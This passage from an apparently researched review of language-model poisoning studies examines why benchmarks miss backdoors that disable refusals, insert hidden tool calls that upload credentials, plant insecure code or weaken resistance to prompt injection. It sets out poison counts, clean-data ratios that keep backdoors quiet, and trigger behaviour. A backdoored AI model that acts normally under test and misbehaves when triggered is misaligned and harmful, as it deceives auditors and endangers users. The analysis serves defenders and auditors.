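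The same explanation applies to the results on GTA, which tests tool use and so is one of the benchmarks closest to the planted fault. The larger model's score fell from 54.4 to 46.6 after poisoned SFT, but it also fell to 47.6 after clean SFT.

The scoring method could also have caused a false alarm. Pallakonda and colleagues used a judge model for most of the tests because a program that looks for answers in a fixed format gave misleading results. After fine-tuning, the program's scores dropped by 5 to 40 points on several benchmarks because the models had changed how they presented their answers, while the judge's scores stayed stable. An auditor using the program might have mistaken the drop for serious damage, although it was not evidence of poisoning or lost knowledge.

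### What an average can hide

The averages for the smaller SilentCall model hide large differences on individual tests. On MMLU, the clean control scored 68.0 and the model with poisoned SFT 61.7. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, the scores were 67.3 and 56.6. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the control scored only 11.1 and the poisoned model 30.0, so judging by this test alone, the clean model would seem to be the damaged one. These gains and losses nearly cancel in the average, where the poisoned model leads by 0.6 points. Without the three competition coding tests, it would trail by about 1.5 points.

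MMLU has more than 14,000 questions, so a difference of 6.3 points is too large to be due to chance in which questions the test includes, but the poison may not be the cause. Each model size had only one clean control, so it is unknown how much two clean training runs would differ. The poisoned dataset was also twice as large as the clean one, so the poisoned model trained for 398 steps and the control for 200, and the longer training may explain some of the difference.

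The larger model had smaller differences in the same direction, with the poisoned version scoring 1.4 points below the control on MMLU and 4.7 points below on HellaSwag. The comparison is worth repeating with several controls trained for as long as the poisoned models. The claim by Pallakonda and colleagues that their attack leaves no trace on standard benchmarks holds for average scores but remains unproven for individual benchmarks.

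Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) provide many more comparisons in *ToxScreen*. They built about 800 backdoored models from six existing models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The planted faults make a model comply with harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, answer in a strongly negative tone, or speak negatively about a particular public figure. In the last case, the trigger is the person's presence in the conversation. Poisoned examples made up 1 to 10 percent of the whole training mixture, with 10 percent for most models. The researchers also trained a matching clean control for every configuration.

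They scored the models on HellaSwag, ARC (school science questions), WinoGrande (working out what an ambiguous word refers to) and TruthfulQA. The average over the four tests stayed within about 2.5 percent of the clean control's. Scores on the first three also changed little, but the TruthfulQA score changed by up to 10 percent. Averaging makes such a change look smaller, because if one score moves by 10 points and the other three don't change, the average moves by only 2.5.

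Some of the backdoors did not work, which slightly weakens the evidence that benchmarks miss them. Even the strongest backdoor for negative tone succeeded in only 5 percent of cases in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8 percent in the 70-billion-parameter one. The attack changed these models so little that their normal average benchmark scores are unsurprising. Many other backdoors worked, and some succeeded in every test case.

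The table compares the five studies.

| Study | Planted fault | Training stage | What the attack changed | What the benchmarks showed | Clean control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Backdoor that switches off refusals | SFT | With the long-sentence trigger, 96 to 99% compliance with harmful requests | MT-Bench 5 to 9% lower than before fine-tuning | None for the benchmark scores |
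| Fu and colleagues | Backdoor that inserts a name or lowers one quality of the answers | Preference training, mainly DPO | Mentions of the name rose by less than 1 point in one model and by more than 80 in another | Without the trigger, mentions usually stayed within 3 points of the control | Yes |
| Hillel and colleagues | Preference for insecure code, without a secret trigger | Preference training with KTO | Insecure code in 60% of open coding tasks | TinyMMLU stayed at about 70% | Mainly a comparison with the model before training |
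| Pallakonda and colleagues | Backdoor that adds a hidden tool call | SFT, in some versions followed by reinforcement learning | With the trigger, the hidden call in at least 99.6% of requests | Average of 18 tests within 1.3 points of the control, with larger differences on single tests | Yes, one per model size |
| Hughes and colleagues | Backdoors affecting refusals, safety labels, tone or opinions of one person | SFT | With the trigger, from 5 to 100% success for the strongest backdoor of each kind in each model | Average of four tests within about 2.5% of the control, TruthfulQA up to 10% away | Yes, one per configuration |

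### What refusal tests pick up

The most obvious safety benchmark for a model with a backdoor that disables refusals is a list of harmful requests. Cao and colleagues gave their backdoored models the 300 requests mentioned earlier without the trigger, and the models refused between 99.3 and 100 percent of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo had refused only 85.3 percent before the attack. The attack therefore raised its safety score on this test by almost 15 points, while adding a backdoor that made it comply with 96 percent of the same requests when the trigger was present.

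The attack looked easier to detect on a second list, which had only 50 requests. The smaller Llama model refused 98 percent of them before the attack and 82 percent afterwards, so it complied with eight more. An auditor might well have noticed this drop. But the test again had no clean control, and without one a fall in refusals is weak evidence of tampering.

Some of the ToxScreen models would have failed this kind of test badly. With the strongest backdoor against refusals, the 12-billion-parameter model complied with 45 percent of harmful requests even without the trigger, and the 8-billion-parameter model with 23 percent. Hughes and colleagues point out that a defender would not deploy a model with such results. But the 70-billion-parameter model complied with none of the requests without the trigger and 40 percent with it.

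A refusal benchmark can stop a badly made backdoor from reaching users, because the model looks unsafe even if the backdoor itself isn't identified. It gives little protection against a well-made one, because the attacker can include refusals in the training data, as Cao and colleagues did, and these may even improve the score.

### Truthfulness and bias

Four of the 18 benchmarks in the SilentCall study measure safety. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test for social stereotypes, and XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Pallakonda and colleagues concluded that these four could not separate the poisoned models from the clean controls.

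On TruthfulQA, the larger model scored 67.0 before fine-tuning, 55.3 after clean SFT and 55.6 after poisoned SFT, so clean training alone lowered the score about as much as poisoned training did. The smaller model fell from 57.0 to 52.0 with clean data and to 48.5 with poisoned data, which put the poisoned model 3.5 points below the clean control. On XSTest, the poisoned models scored 2.4 and 3.0 points higher than the controls, although damage from poisoning should have made them worse. On CrowS-Pairs, they scored 2.4 and 3.2 points lower than the controls.

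The largest gap was on BBQ, where the larger model scored 92.3 after clean SFT and 84.6 after poisoned SFT. The two versions with reinforcement learning scored about 86, but both were built on the same SFT model, so they are not independent confirmation. In the smaller model, the gap was only 1.6 points. Clean fine-tuning had lowered that model's BBQ score by 11 points, so scores on this test can change substantially without any poison.

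The same researchers did detect the backdoor by checking tool calls, sampling at high temperature, and comparing weights with a clean control. Their conclusion about safety benchmarks rests on one clean control per model size, so they can show that the differences are ambiguous but not that they are all noise.

In the ToxScreen results, by contrast, backdoors that suppressed refusals lowered TruthfulQA scores relative to the clean control, while backdoors that planted a negative tone or hostility to one person raised them. The other three tests showed no such pattern. Hughes and colleagues conclude that an unusual TruthfulQA score can reveal tampering even when the average looks normal.

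A post on the forum LessWrong by Hughes, Xing and colleagues says the poisoned models' TruthfulQA scores ranged from about 7.5 points below the control to 10 points above it. The post summarises the same project and has the same contributors, so it is not independent evidence. It says the shift implies that the training changed the models more widely than the attacker needed, even when no trigger was present. It also calls the attacks naive and says that models poisoned this way are unlikely to be put into use. If the attacks are naive, the TruthfulQA shift may be a result of crude training that a more careful attack would avoid.

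The two studies' results are compatible because the planted faults were different. A hidden tool call doesn't change the written answer. The ToxScreen faults change what a model is willing to say or how it judges its subject, which is much closer to what TruthfulQA measures. This could also explain the directions of the shifts, since a model trained to be negative might reject popular myths more often, and one trained to comply might go along with them more often. Neither study tested this explanation.

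The amount of poisoned data does not explain the disagreement in any simple way. Poisoned examples made up half of the training set for the main SilentCall models, yet the larger poisoned model and its control scored almost the same on TruthfulQA. For the ToxScreen models, the poisoned share was at most 10 percent.

### Could TruthfulQA serve as an alarm?

ToxScreen has the better evidence that TruthfulQA scores can shift, because it covers many models and several faults. The average shift also differed in direction between faults, which would be unlikely if it were only random variation between training runs. But an auditor needs a baseline to measure a shift. Hughes and colleagues used a matched clean control, while the defender they describe has no trusted reference model and no access to the training data. That defender could measure a suspect model's TruthfulQA score but would not know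 what the score should have been.

The obvious substitute is the public model from which the suspect was made, but the SilentCall scores show how this comparison could mislead. Suppose an auditor flags any model whose TruthfulQA score differs from the original model's by more than 7.5 points, the lower end of the ToxScreen range. This rule would flag both models with poisoned SFT, whose scores fell by 8.5 and 11.4 points, but also the larger clean control, whose score fell by 11.7. Raising the threshold to 11.5 points would clear both poisoned models and still flag the clean one.

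These thresholds come from different experiments, and the effect of clean training depends on the data. An auditor might do better to compare the suspect model with versions of the same public model that were fine-tuned for similar purposes without planted faults. Their TruthfulQA scores would show the normal range, and a suspect model far outside it would deserve a closer look. Neither study provides such a range, which would have to be fairly narrow to be useful because the largest shift in ToxScreen was only about 10 points.

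TruthfulQA is also hard to use as an alarm because two of the ToxScreen faults raised the score, a change developers usually welcome. An alarm that caught these faults would have to flag higher scores, so it would also flag models that developers had deliberately made more truthful. And because the questions are public, a publisher who retrains a model until its benchmark scores look right can do the same for TruthfulQA.

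The test is more promising for a developer who is deciding whether to add a dataset from an unfamiliar source. The developer can train one model with the dataset and use another trained without it as a control, much as the Olmo 3 team did when choosing its SFT data. A large difference between their TruthfulQA scores would be a reason to read the dataset's examples and test the model for particular faults. It would not show that the source was malicious, because honest data can also change how a model answers these questions.

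## Why do the scores stay the same?

Scores stay the same largely because each is an average over the benchmark's own questions, so a fault that shows on few or none of them changes the score little or not at all. Poisoned examples with competent answers also need not damage a model's other skills. Any small effect that remains is hard to tell from chance.

### A limit on how far a backdoor can move a score

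Suppose a benchmark has *n* questions, each worth between 0 and 1 points, and a backdoor's trigger occurs in *k* of them. Let *p* = *k*/*n* be the share of questions with the trigger. Suppose also that the poisoned model does exactly what its clean control does whenever the trigger is absent. The questions without the trigger then add nothing to the difference between the two scores. Each question with the trigger can add at most 1/*n*, so

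|poisoned score − clean score| ≤ *k* × 1/*n* = *p*

A backdoor whose trigger occurs in 1 percent of a benchmark's questions can lower the score by at most one percentage point, even if it makes the model get all of those questions wrong. The actual drop would be smaller, because the clean model also gets some of them wrong. If the trigger occurs in a fraction *p* of the questions and the clean model answers 63 percent of those correctly, the score can fall by at most 0.63*p*.

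Pallakonda and colleagues explain that benchmarks measure average behaviour, while the backdoor in their SilentCall models changes behaviour only when triggered. The trigger is a date from a chosen year in the text the model receives. A question about insulin contains no date, so *p* is zero unless the testing software supplies one from that year.

Real poisoned models match their controls only roughly when the trigger is absent. If training also changes the results on a further share *q* of the questions, all trigger-free, the limit rises to *p* + *q*. If no MMLU question contained the trigger, the smaller SilentCall model's 6.3-point deficit on that benchmark would have to come from such side effects or chance, rather than from the hidden tool call.

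### Rare triggers and the number of trials

If a trigger occurs in one of every 10,000 questions like those in MMLU, the chance that at least one of the benchmark's 14,042 questions contains it is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^14,042, or about 75 percent. But one changed answer moves the score by only 1/14,042, or 0.007 percentage points. Four changed answers would move it by 0.03 points, and the chance of more than four triggering questions is below 2 percent. Llama-3 already got about 5,100 MMLU questions wrong after clean training, and the total does not show whether one more wrong answer had an unusual cause.

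A tester who reads the outputs needs to see the behaviour only once, provided they recognise it. The chance of missing it in *n* random trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5 percent when *pn* is about 3, so the tester needs about 3/*p* trials to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. For the trigger above, that means 30,000 trials, or twice as many if the backdoor works only half the time.

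If a tester runs *n* trials without seeing the behaviour, they can say with 95 percent confidence that it occurs in less than 3/*n* of cases. For 14,042 trials, that is about one in 4,700. This limit applies only to the population from which the trials came. If the trigger never occurs in that population, no number of trials will reveal the behaviour. A million SilentCall conversations from before the chosen year could all lack the trigger, but from the first day of that year, every conversation that states the date would contain it.

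Some backdoors leak, meaning that the model sometimes issues the hidden command on ordinary requests, which gives a tester a better chance of finding them. The leakiest SilentCall model did this 0.6 percent of the time, so a tester who records tool calls would have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once in about 500 ordinary requests. But one of the six poisoned versions issued no hidden command in 1,000 such requests.

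### One instruction at a time

Scores stay the same under PoisonedAlign because the attack changes which instruction the model obeys when the data contain a second one. It doesn't depend on a rare trigger.

Each question in MMLU, GPQA and GSM8K contains only one instruction, to answer the question, and its data come from the people who wrote the test. The poisoned model has no competing instruction to follow, so it answers the question. Even if any attacker could write an injection that exploits the weakness, no item in these benchmarks would reveal it.

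The usual MMLU format may even favor the poisoned model. Testers often put five solved questions before the one the model must answer, so a model that has learned to act on the last request in a prompt will respond to the correct question. This is only a conjecture, but if it is right, the habit doesn't hurt the model's test score, even though it can be dangerous in an application that reads text from untrusted sources.

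Shao and colleagues adapted two older poisoning attacks for comparison, and the results suggest that the weakness comes from the conflict between instructions rather than from poisoning in general. Swapping preferred and rejected answers changed Llama-3's strict injection success by only 0.01, and planting a backdoor triggered by a keyword changed it by −0.01. When the researchers used the wording of an injection as the trigger but left the second instruction out of the training example, success rose by 0.11. PoisonedAlign, whose examples contain both instructions, raised it by 0.27.

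A test can also miss a fault because it scores the wrong part of the output. Suppose every question in a benchmark contained the SilentCall trigger, so that *p* was 1. If the model still gave the right answer alongside its hidden command, a scoring program that checks only the answer would give it full marks. The insecure scripts in the study by Hillel and colleagues could pass in a similar way. A program that doesn't check a security certificate can still fetch the right data, so a coding test that checks only the result would mark it correct.

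### Poisoned examples with competent answers

Benchmark prompts don't contain the competing instructions that trigger the planted behaviour, so it doesn't affect the scores. Training on bad data might still have made the model worse at everything else. Shao and colleagues attribute the stable scores to the quality of their poisoned examples. Each preferred response is a good answer to a real instruction, and its only fault is that it answers the wrong one. Training on such a response can reinforce clear writing and correct reasoning much as a clean example would.

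The poisoned conversations in the SilentCall data also let the model practise the legitimate work, which may be why the poisoned models did that work about as well as the clean controls. An attacker who filled the data with wrong answers would train the model to give wrong answers, and a capability benchmark would be more likely to detect the damage.

The explanation is plausible, but the PoisonedAlign scores alone cannot confirm it. A short training run on 1,100 examples might leave MMLU almost unchanged regardless of the quality of the answers. A direct test would be to train one model on poisoned examples with competent answers and another on the same number with incompetent answers, then compare both with a clean control.

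### How much of the difference could be chance?

Even equally capable models rarely get identical scores, partly because any benchmark is only a sample of the questions it could have contained. The standard error estimates how much a score would typically vary from one such sample to another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a score *s* on *n* questions with right or wrong answers:

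standard error = √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*)

Llama-3 scored 76.6 percent on GSM8K after clean training and 75.3 percent after poisoned training. With 1,319 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points. If the two scores are treated as coming from separate samples, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, or about 1.7 points. The 1.3-point drop is smaller than this error.

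The table applies the calculation to all the published PoisonedAlign scores. Each cell gives the poisoned score minus the clean score in percentage points, with the unpaired standard error in brackets. The GPQA column assumes the main set of 448 questions, and its standard errors would be about 1.5 times as large for the set of 198 that many testers use.

| Model | MMLU | GPQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
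| Llama-3 | +0.2 (0.6) | +0.9 (3.1) | −1.3 (1.7) |
| Gemma | +0.2 (0.6) | −0.7 (2.7) | −0.2 (1.8) |
| Llama-2 | +0.2 (0.6) | +1.1 (2.5) | +0.5 (1.6) |
| Falcon | −0.5 (0.5) | +2.7 (2.3) | +0.4 (0.7) |

Eleven of the twelve differences are no larger than their standard error. The exception, Falcon on GPQA, is 1.2 times its standard error, and researchers usually require a ratio of about two to call a difference significant.

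The stable scores don't prove that the poisoning did no harm. The 95 percent interval for Llama-3 on GSM8K runs from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 2.0, so the published scores are compatible with a real loss of four points. The interval for MMLU is much narrower, from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 1.3.

These errors leave out some sources of variation, such as how the score would change if the researchers trained the same model again with a different random seed. The simple formula can also greatly understate the error when questions come in related groups. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct error was three times the simple one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small.

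The scoring method can affect a benchmark result more than any of the factors above. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's output, and the GSM8K score rose from 23.2 to 56.6 percent. A poisoned model can therefore be compared with its control only if the same program scores both.

### Answers that change while the score does not

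Both models answer the same questions, and an easy question is usually easy for both. The calculation above treats their scores as if they came from different tests. Comparing the results question by question removes much of the variation they share and shows how many answers changed, which can't be seen from the totals.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, showed that many of a model's answers can change while its accuracy stays almost the same. They studied compression, which makes a model cheaper to run, for instance by storing its weights less precisely. They compared the original and compressed models by counting flips, the questions that only one of the two answered correctly. Across six compression schemes and seven tests, accuracy stayed within 2 percent of the original, while up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped. With one scheme that stores weights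 in 4 bits, 8 to 16 percent of MMLU answers flipped.

The gains and losses nearly cancel, which is odd because three of the four options in each question are wrong. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the model's lower confidence in its wrong answers, measuring confidence as the gap in probability between its first and second choices. For Llama-2-70b on MMLU, this gap averaged 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily. In the 4-bit version, 5.0 percent of the right answers changed, compared with 13.2 percent of the wrong ones.

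Confidence alone doesn't fully explain why the scores stay the same. At these rates, a model with 60 percent accuracy would keep its score only if 57 percent of its changed wrong answers became right. Choosing at random among the other three options would make 33 percent of them right. The model's second choice must therefore often be right when its first is wrong, which seems reasonable for a model that has partly understood the question.

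These measurements concern compression, not poisoning, but fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the same kind of cancellation could occur between a poisoned model and its clean control.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, turn the comparison into a statistical test. Let *b* be the number of questions that only the original model gets right and *c* the number that only the changed model gets right. The questions on which both succeed or both fail are irrelevant to the difference. If neither model is better, each flip is equally likely to go either way, as with a fair coin. The test asks how often a fair coin would give a split as uneven as the one between *b* and *c*. When there is no true difference, the standard error is

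√(flip rate/*n*)

With 50 percent accuracy and a flip rate of 10 percent, the unpaired formula overstates the error by a factor of about 2.2. In the experiments, the paired test could detect a loss of 0.3 percent.

The 1.3-point drop on GSM8K amounts to about 17 fewer correct answers, and how easily chance could explain it depends on how many answers flipped. If 51 flipped, with 34 lost and 17 gained, a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven in the same direction only about 1 percent of the time. If 251 flipped, with 134 lost and 117 gained, it would do so about 16 percent of the time. The published totals are the same in both cases. Both are realistic, judging by Singh's comparisons between compressed models and their originals, which disagreed on about 4 percent of GSM8K questions at the lower quartile and 20 percent at the upper.

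Singh examined 1,707 comparisons involving models with 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. The median flip rate was about five times the median change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons, the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of these they got different questions right.

Singh also stresses that failing to detect a difference does not establish equivalence. To show equivalence, researchers should choose a margin in advance and show that the difference lies within it. With a margin of two points and the level of disagreement typical of compressed models, this takes 2,164 questions on MMLU, 1,184 on GSM8K and 749 on GPQA. MMLU has far more questions than that, GSM8K has barely enough, and the main GPQA set has too few. These numbers assume that the true difference is zero, and more questions are needed if it isn't. A poisoned model and its control might also disagree more often than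 Singh's pairs did, which would raise the numbers further.

Kübler and colleagues point out that answers can flip even when nobody has altered the model, because rounding errors vary with the hardware and with the other requests processed at the same time. A large number of flips is therefore not evidence of tampering. They cite work in which such effects changed the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 9 percent. To detect poison, one needs to know how many flips occur between two clean models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* makes this kind of check first, by comparing two samples from the same model. For alignment data, the equivalent would be to compare two clean controls trained with different random seeds.

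Averaging several answers per question can reduce the noise further by reducing the variation in a model's answers to the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that, in paired comparisons, this variation is usually larger than the variation due to the choice of questions. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) measures change without relying on correct answers. In 802 compressed or otherwise altered models, the share of next-token choices that changed was close to a standard measure of distance between the original and altered models' probabilities.

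All these methods make a comparison more sensitive to side effects of poisoning. They don't reveal a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the questions, because a model that answers every question the same way as its control produces no flips to count.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Rare failures that nobody planted pose a similar sampling problem, because a test may contain a thousand requests while a deployed model receives billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures in deployment from the smaller test. Their method starts with a request's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled response to it shows a given behaviour. A model that refuses a request 999 times out of 1,000 will usually look safe in a single trial, but the request's elicitation probability is still 0.001.

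The highest elicitation probability in a set of requests tends to rise in a regular way as the set grows. To use this regularity, Jones and colleagues convert each probability *P* into a score, −log(−log *P*). Let *Q*(*n*) be the score that only one request in *n* exceeds. For large *n*, the relation is roughly a straight line:

log(1/*n*) = *aQ*(*n*) + *b*

The method estimates the constants *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line. For example, suppose the one-in-100 request has an elicitation probability of 0.1 percent and the one-in-1,000 request has 1 percent. The line predicts about 5 percent for the one-in-10,000 request and 13 percent for the one-in-100,000 request.

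In the main misuse experiments, the researchers used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. The researchers tested two Claude models from 2024 and their base models.

The method could help an auditor measure a general weakening. The auditor could estimate how likely each of a thousand injections is to elicit a given behaviour from a suspect model and from its clean control, then forecast how well the best of 100,000 injections would work on each model. The forecasts might differ even if few of the thousand injections succeeded in a single trial. Jones and colleagues did not try this on poisoned models, and the auditor would still need to specify the behaviour in advance.

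A backdoor can break the assumptions behind the forecast. The straight line works when the highest scores in the test already belong to the same tail as the dangerous requests. But a backdoor like SilentCall's almost never fires without the trigger and almost always fires with it. A line fitted to requests without the trigger describes how often the backdoor fires by accident, and doesn't predict the jump when the trigger appears.

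Jones and colleagues also assume that test requests and later requests come from the same distribution, but acknowledge that adversaries may adapt. An attacker who planted a trigger knows which request to send, so the rarity of that request in ordinary traffic offers no protection. If the trigger is a date, the attacker doesn't need to send a request.

Later work tries to generate examples of rare behaviour instead of forecasting how often it occurs. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for producing likely transcripts that show a chosen behaviour, such as profanity or a switch of language. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline that samples from the model until the behaviour turns up, then fine-tunes the model on the collected examples. Collecting each example takes 1/*p* trials on average, where *p* is the probability that a sample shows the behaviour, so the baseline can't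 start fine-tuning if the trigger never occurs in the sampled prompts.

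## Under what conditions does a manipulation stay hidden?

A backdoor barely changes a benchmark score if the poisoned model behaves like its clean control whenever the trigger is absent. Attackers don't always achieve this. The model doesn't learn the backdoor if there are too few poisoned examples, and it misbehaves on ordinary requests if there are too few clean ones. Some triggers are also broader than the attacker intended. Later training may weaken a backdoor or have almost no effect on it.

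### How many poisoned examples it takes

The PoisonedAlign study did not establish whether an attacker must poison the same share of a larger dataset or only the same number of examples. For backdoors, two other studies suggest that the same number is enough.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer English questions in German when a trigger was present. They used training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, and attack success passed 80 percent with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at every size. That is 5 to 9 percent of the smallest set and less than 0.1 percent of the largest. The amount of clean data also had little effect on a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests.

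Souly and colleagues also fitted a formula to the fine-tuning results, in which the number of poisoned examples needed grows roughly as log log *n*, where *n* is the size of the training set. If the number were exactly proportional to log log *n*, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples would raise it by only about 26 percent. They warn that many formulas fit the same data, so it would be unwise to extend this one to training sets of several million examples.

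The pattern was the same in pretraining, across models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the larger ones trained on more text. With 250 poisoned documents, every model wrote gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

Pallakonda and colleagues compared how the number of poisoned examples and their share of the training data affected the installation of a hidden tool call. In 161 training runs on the 4-billion-parameter model, they varied the poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if the model issued the hidden command on at least 90 percent of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, even when those examples made up close to half of the data. Installation became common with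 about 1,000 or more poisoned examples.

Their claim that the poisoned share shows no steady trend is a little too strong. None of the 18 runs with the lowest shares, up to 15 percent, installed the backdoor, while 21 of the 24 with shares above 55 percent did. The rate dips between 35 and 45 percent, but that band has only 17 runs, so the dip could easily be chance. The floor of 750 is better evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters, because it held while the amount of clean data varied fourfold.

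A run that missed the 90 percent mark did not necessarily produce a safe model. In one setting, with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four runs with different random seeds ended with attack success rates of 99.7, 99.6, 88.6 and 23.1 percent. The manipulation counts as installed only in the first two, but an agent that uploads credentials on even 23 percent of triggered requests is unsafe. The training loss, which developers watch to see whether training is going well, differed by less than 0.007 between the four runs, so it was not a useful warning sign.

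The two studies' thresholds are far apart, perhaps partly because the models were trained differently. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive weight updates on poisoned data. In their German experiment, they updated the weights after every example, while Pallakonda and colleagues updated them once every 32 examples. The learning rate also matters. When Souly and colleagues raised it sixteenfold, the number of poisoned examples needed fell from 90 to 20. A developer therefore can't treat 750, or any other number from these experiments, as a safe number of poisoned examples.

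If the number of poisoned examples matters rather than their proportion, large datasets offer less protection than their size suggests. A thousand examples would be about 0.04 percent of Olmo 3's SFT data, and a single annotator could plausibly write that many. But neither study fine-tuned on a dataset close to the size of Olmo 3's, and neither tested a general weakening. The effect of PoisonedAlign levelled off when the poisoned set reached about 10 percent of the size of the clean one, which was also about 100 examples, so either the proportion or the number could explain the result.

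### Clean examples that keep a backdoor quiet

For a backdoor to stay hidden, the model must also learn from the clean examples when not to issue the hidden command. Of the 63 backdoors installed in the SilentCall runs, 36 came from data in which poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones. In 31 of those 36, the model issued the hidden command on at most 2 percent of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that 2 percent.

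The table groups the same 63 models by the number of clean examples.

| Clean examples | Installed backdoors | Hidden command on at most 2% of ordinary requests | Median rate on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that a manipulation stays hidden only if the poisoned examples don't outnumber the clean ones. But the number of clean examples may matter in its own right. The manipulation stayed hidden in 34 of 35 models trained with at least 1,988 clean examples, compared with 4 of 28 trained with fewer. This threshold separates the models better than the ratio of poisoned to clean data does, although thresholds chosen after seeing the results tend to look better than they are. The experiment can't fully separate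 the two explanations because no run had more than 3,181 poisoned examples, too few to outnumber the clean ones in the runs with the most clean data.

The noisy models would be easy to catch. If a model issues the hidden command 94 percent of the time, a tester who records tool calls would probably see it on the first request. But an attacker who slips examples into someone else's dataset is unlikely to produce such a noisy model, since the developer's data will nearly always outnumber the poisoned examples.

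Whether a manipulation stays hidden may depend on which examples of normal behavior the training data contain. The paired conversations in SilentCall showed the model exactly how the two cases differed. Souly and colleagues matched every harmful answer in their poisoned data with a refusal given without the trigger. Poems or arithmetic problems might not teach the distinction as well. For a backdoor that switches off refusals, however, a developer's ordinary safety data already contain the many refusals of harmful requests that the attacker needs.

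### Triggers that respond too widely

A backdoor can affect a model's behaviour without its trigger even when most of the training data is clean. Hughes and colleagues used far more clean examples than poisoned ones and included refusals of the same harmful requests without the trigger, yet two of their six models still showed the bad behaviour without it in the refusal tests described earlier. The trigger raised compliance from 23 to 82 percent in the 8-billion-parameter model, but only from 45 to 79 percent in the 12-billion-parameter model. More than half of the 12-billion-parameter model's bad behaviour was therefore visible without the trigger.

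The researchers also added random tokens to their test prompts where the trigger had been during training. In a version of the 8-billion-parameter model with a backdoor that suppresses refusals, the median token led to compliance with 53 percent of harmful requests. In a 4-billion-parameter model trained to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97 percent of the random tokens changed the verdict. These models may have learned to react to any odd addition in that position. But odd additions may also change the behavior of a cleanly trained model, so an auditor would have to try the same tokens on one before drawing a conclusion.

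Backdoors tied to a subject can spread to related subjects. One set of poisoned examples referred to a single American president in several ways. The names of two other presidents, which the attacker had not used as triggers, then switched off refusals in up to 97 percent of cases. An auditor could therefore find such a backdoor without guessing the right president. A capability benchmark would probably still miss it, because a model that stops refusing harmful requests can still correctly answer the MMLU history questions that mention presidents.

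Other backdoors are much more precise. One of Souly and colleagues' Llama models complied with 96 percent of harmful requests when the trigger was present and with none when it was absent. When they tested it with phrases that resembled the trigger, it behaved normally in 93 percent of cases.

Further training on clean text can narrow the range of phrases that trigger a backdoor. Souly and colleagues poisoned the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and the backdoor at first also responded to some phrases similar to its trigger. When they continued training on clean text, responses to the similar phrases soon became rare, while the backdoor itself faded only slowly. For a time, the clean training therefore made the backdoor harder to find without making it harmless.

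### Whether later training removes the backdoor

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training. According to a summary by Souly and colleagues, Hubinger's team fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to either write vulnerable code or repeat a hostile phrase when triggered. Both behaviours survived standard safety training and were most persistent in larger models and in models that reasoned step by step in text hidden from the user. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of the methods tried at removing them, especially from smaller models.

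Souly and colleagues had more success weakening their own backdoors. They took two GPT-3.5 models that switched to German when triggered and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and with at least 100, attack success fell below 30 percent, though not to zero. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought attack success close to zero.

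Model size may explain part of the difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a large model too, but Souly and colleagues think its fine-tuning service probably changes only a small set of added weights. A backdoor confined to those weights might be easier to remove.

The content of the later training probably also matters. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss for each token in an example is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. Training adjusts the token's score inside the model in proportion to 1 − *p*, so it changes little where the model already does what the example shows. A model with a well-made backdoor that disables refusals already refuses harmful requests that lack the trigger, so training it on more such refusals corrects almost nothing.

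The German questions were different because a model would normally answer them in German. This made *p* low for the English answers, so the training pushed strongly against writing German at all. That would weaken the backdoor even though the trigger never appeared. The researchers could design this training because they knew what the backdoor did, whereas a developer who only suspects tampering does not know which behaviour to train against.

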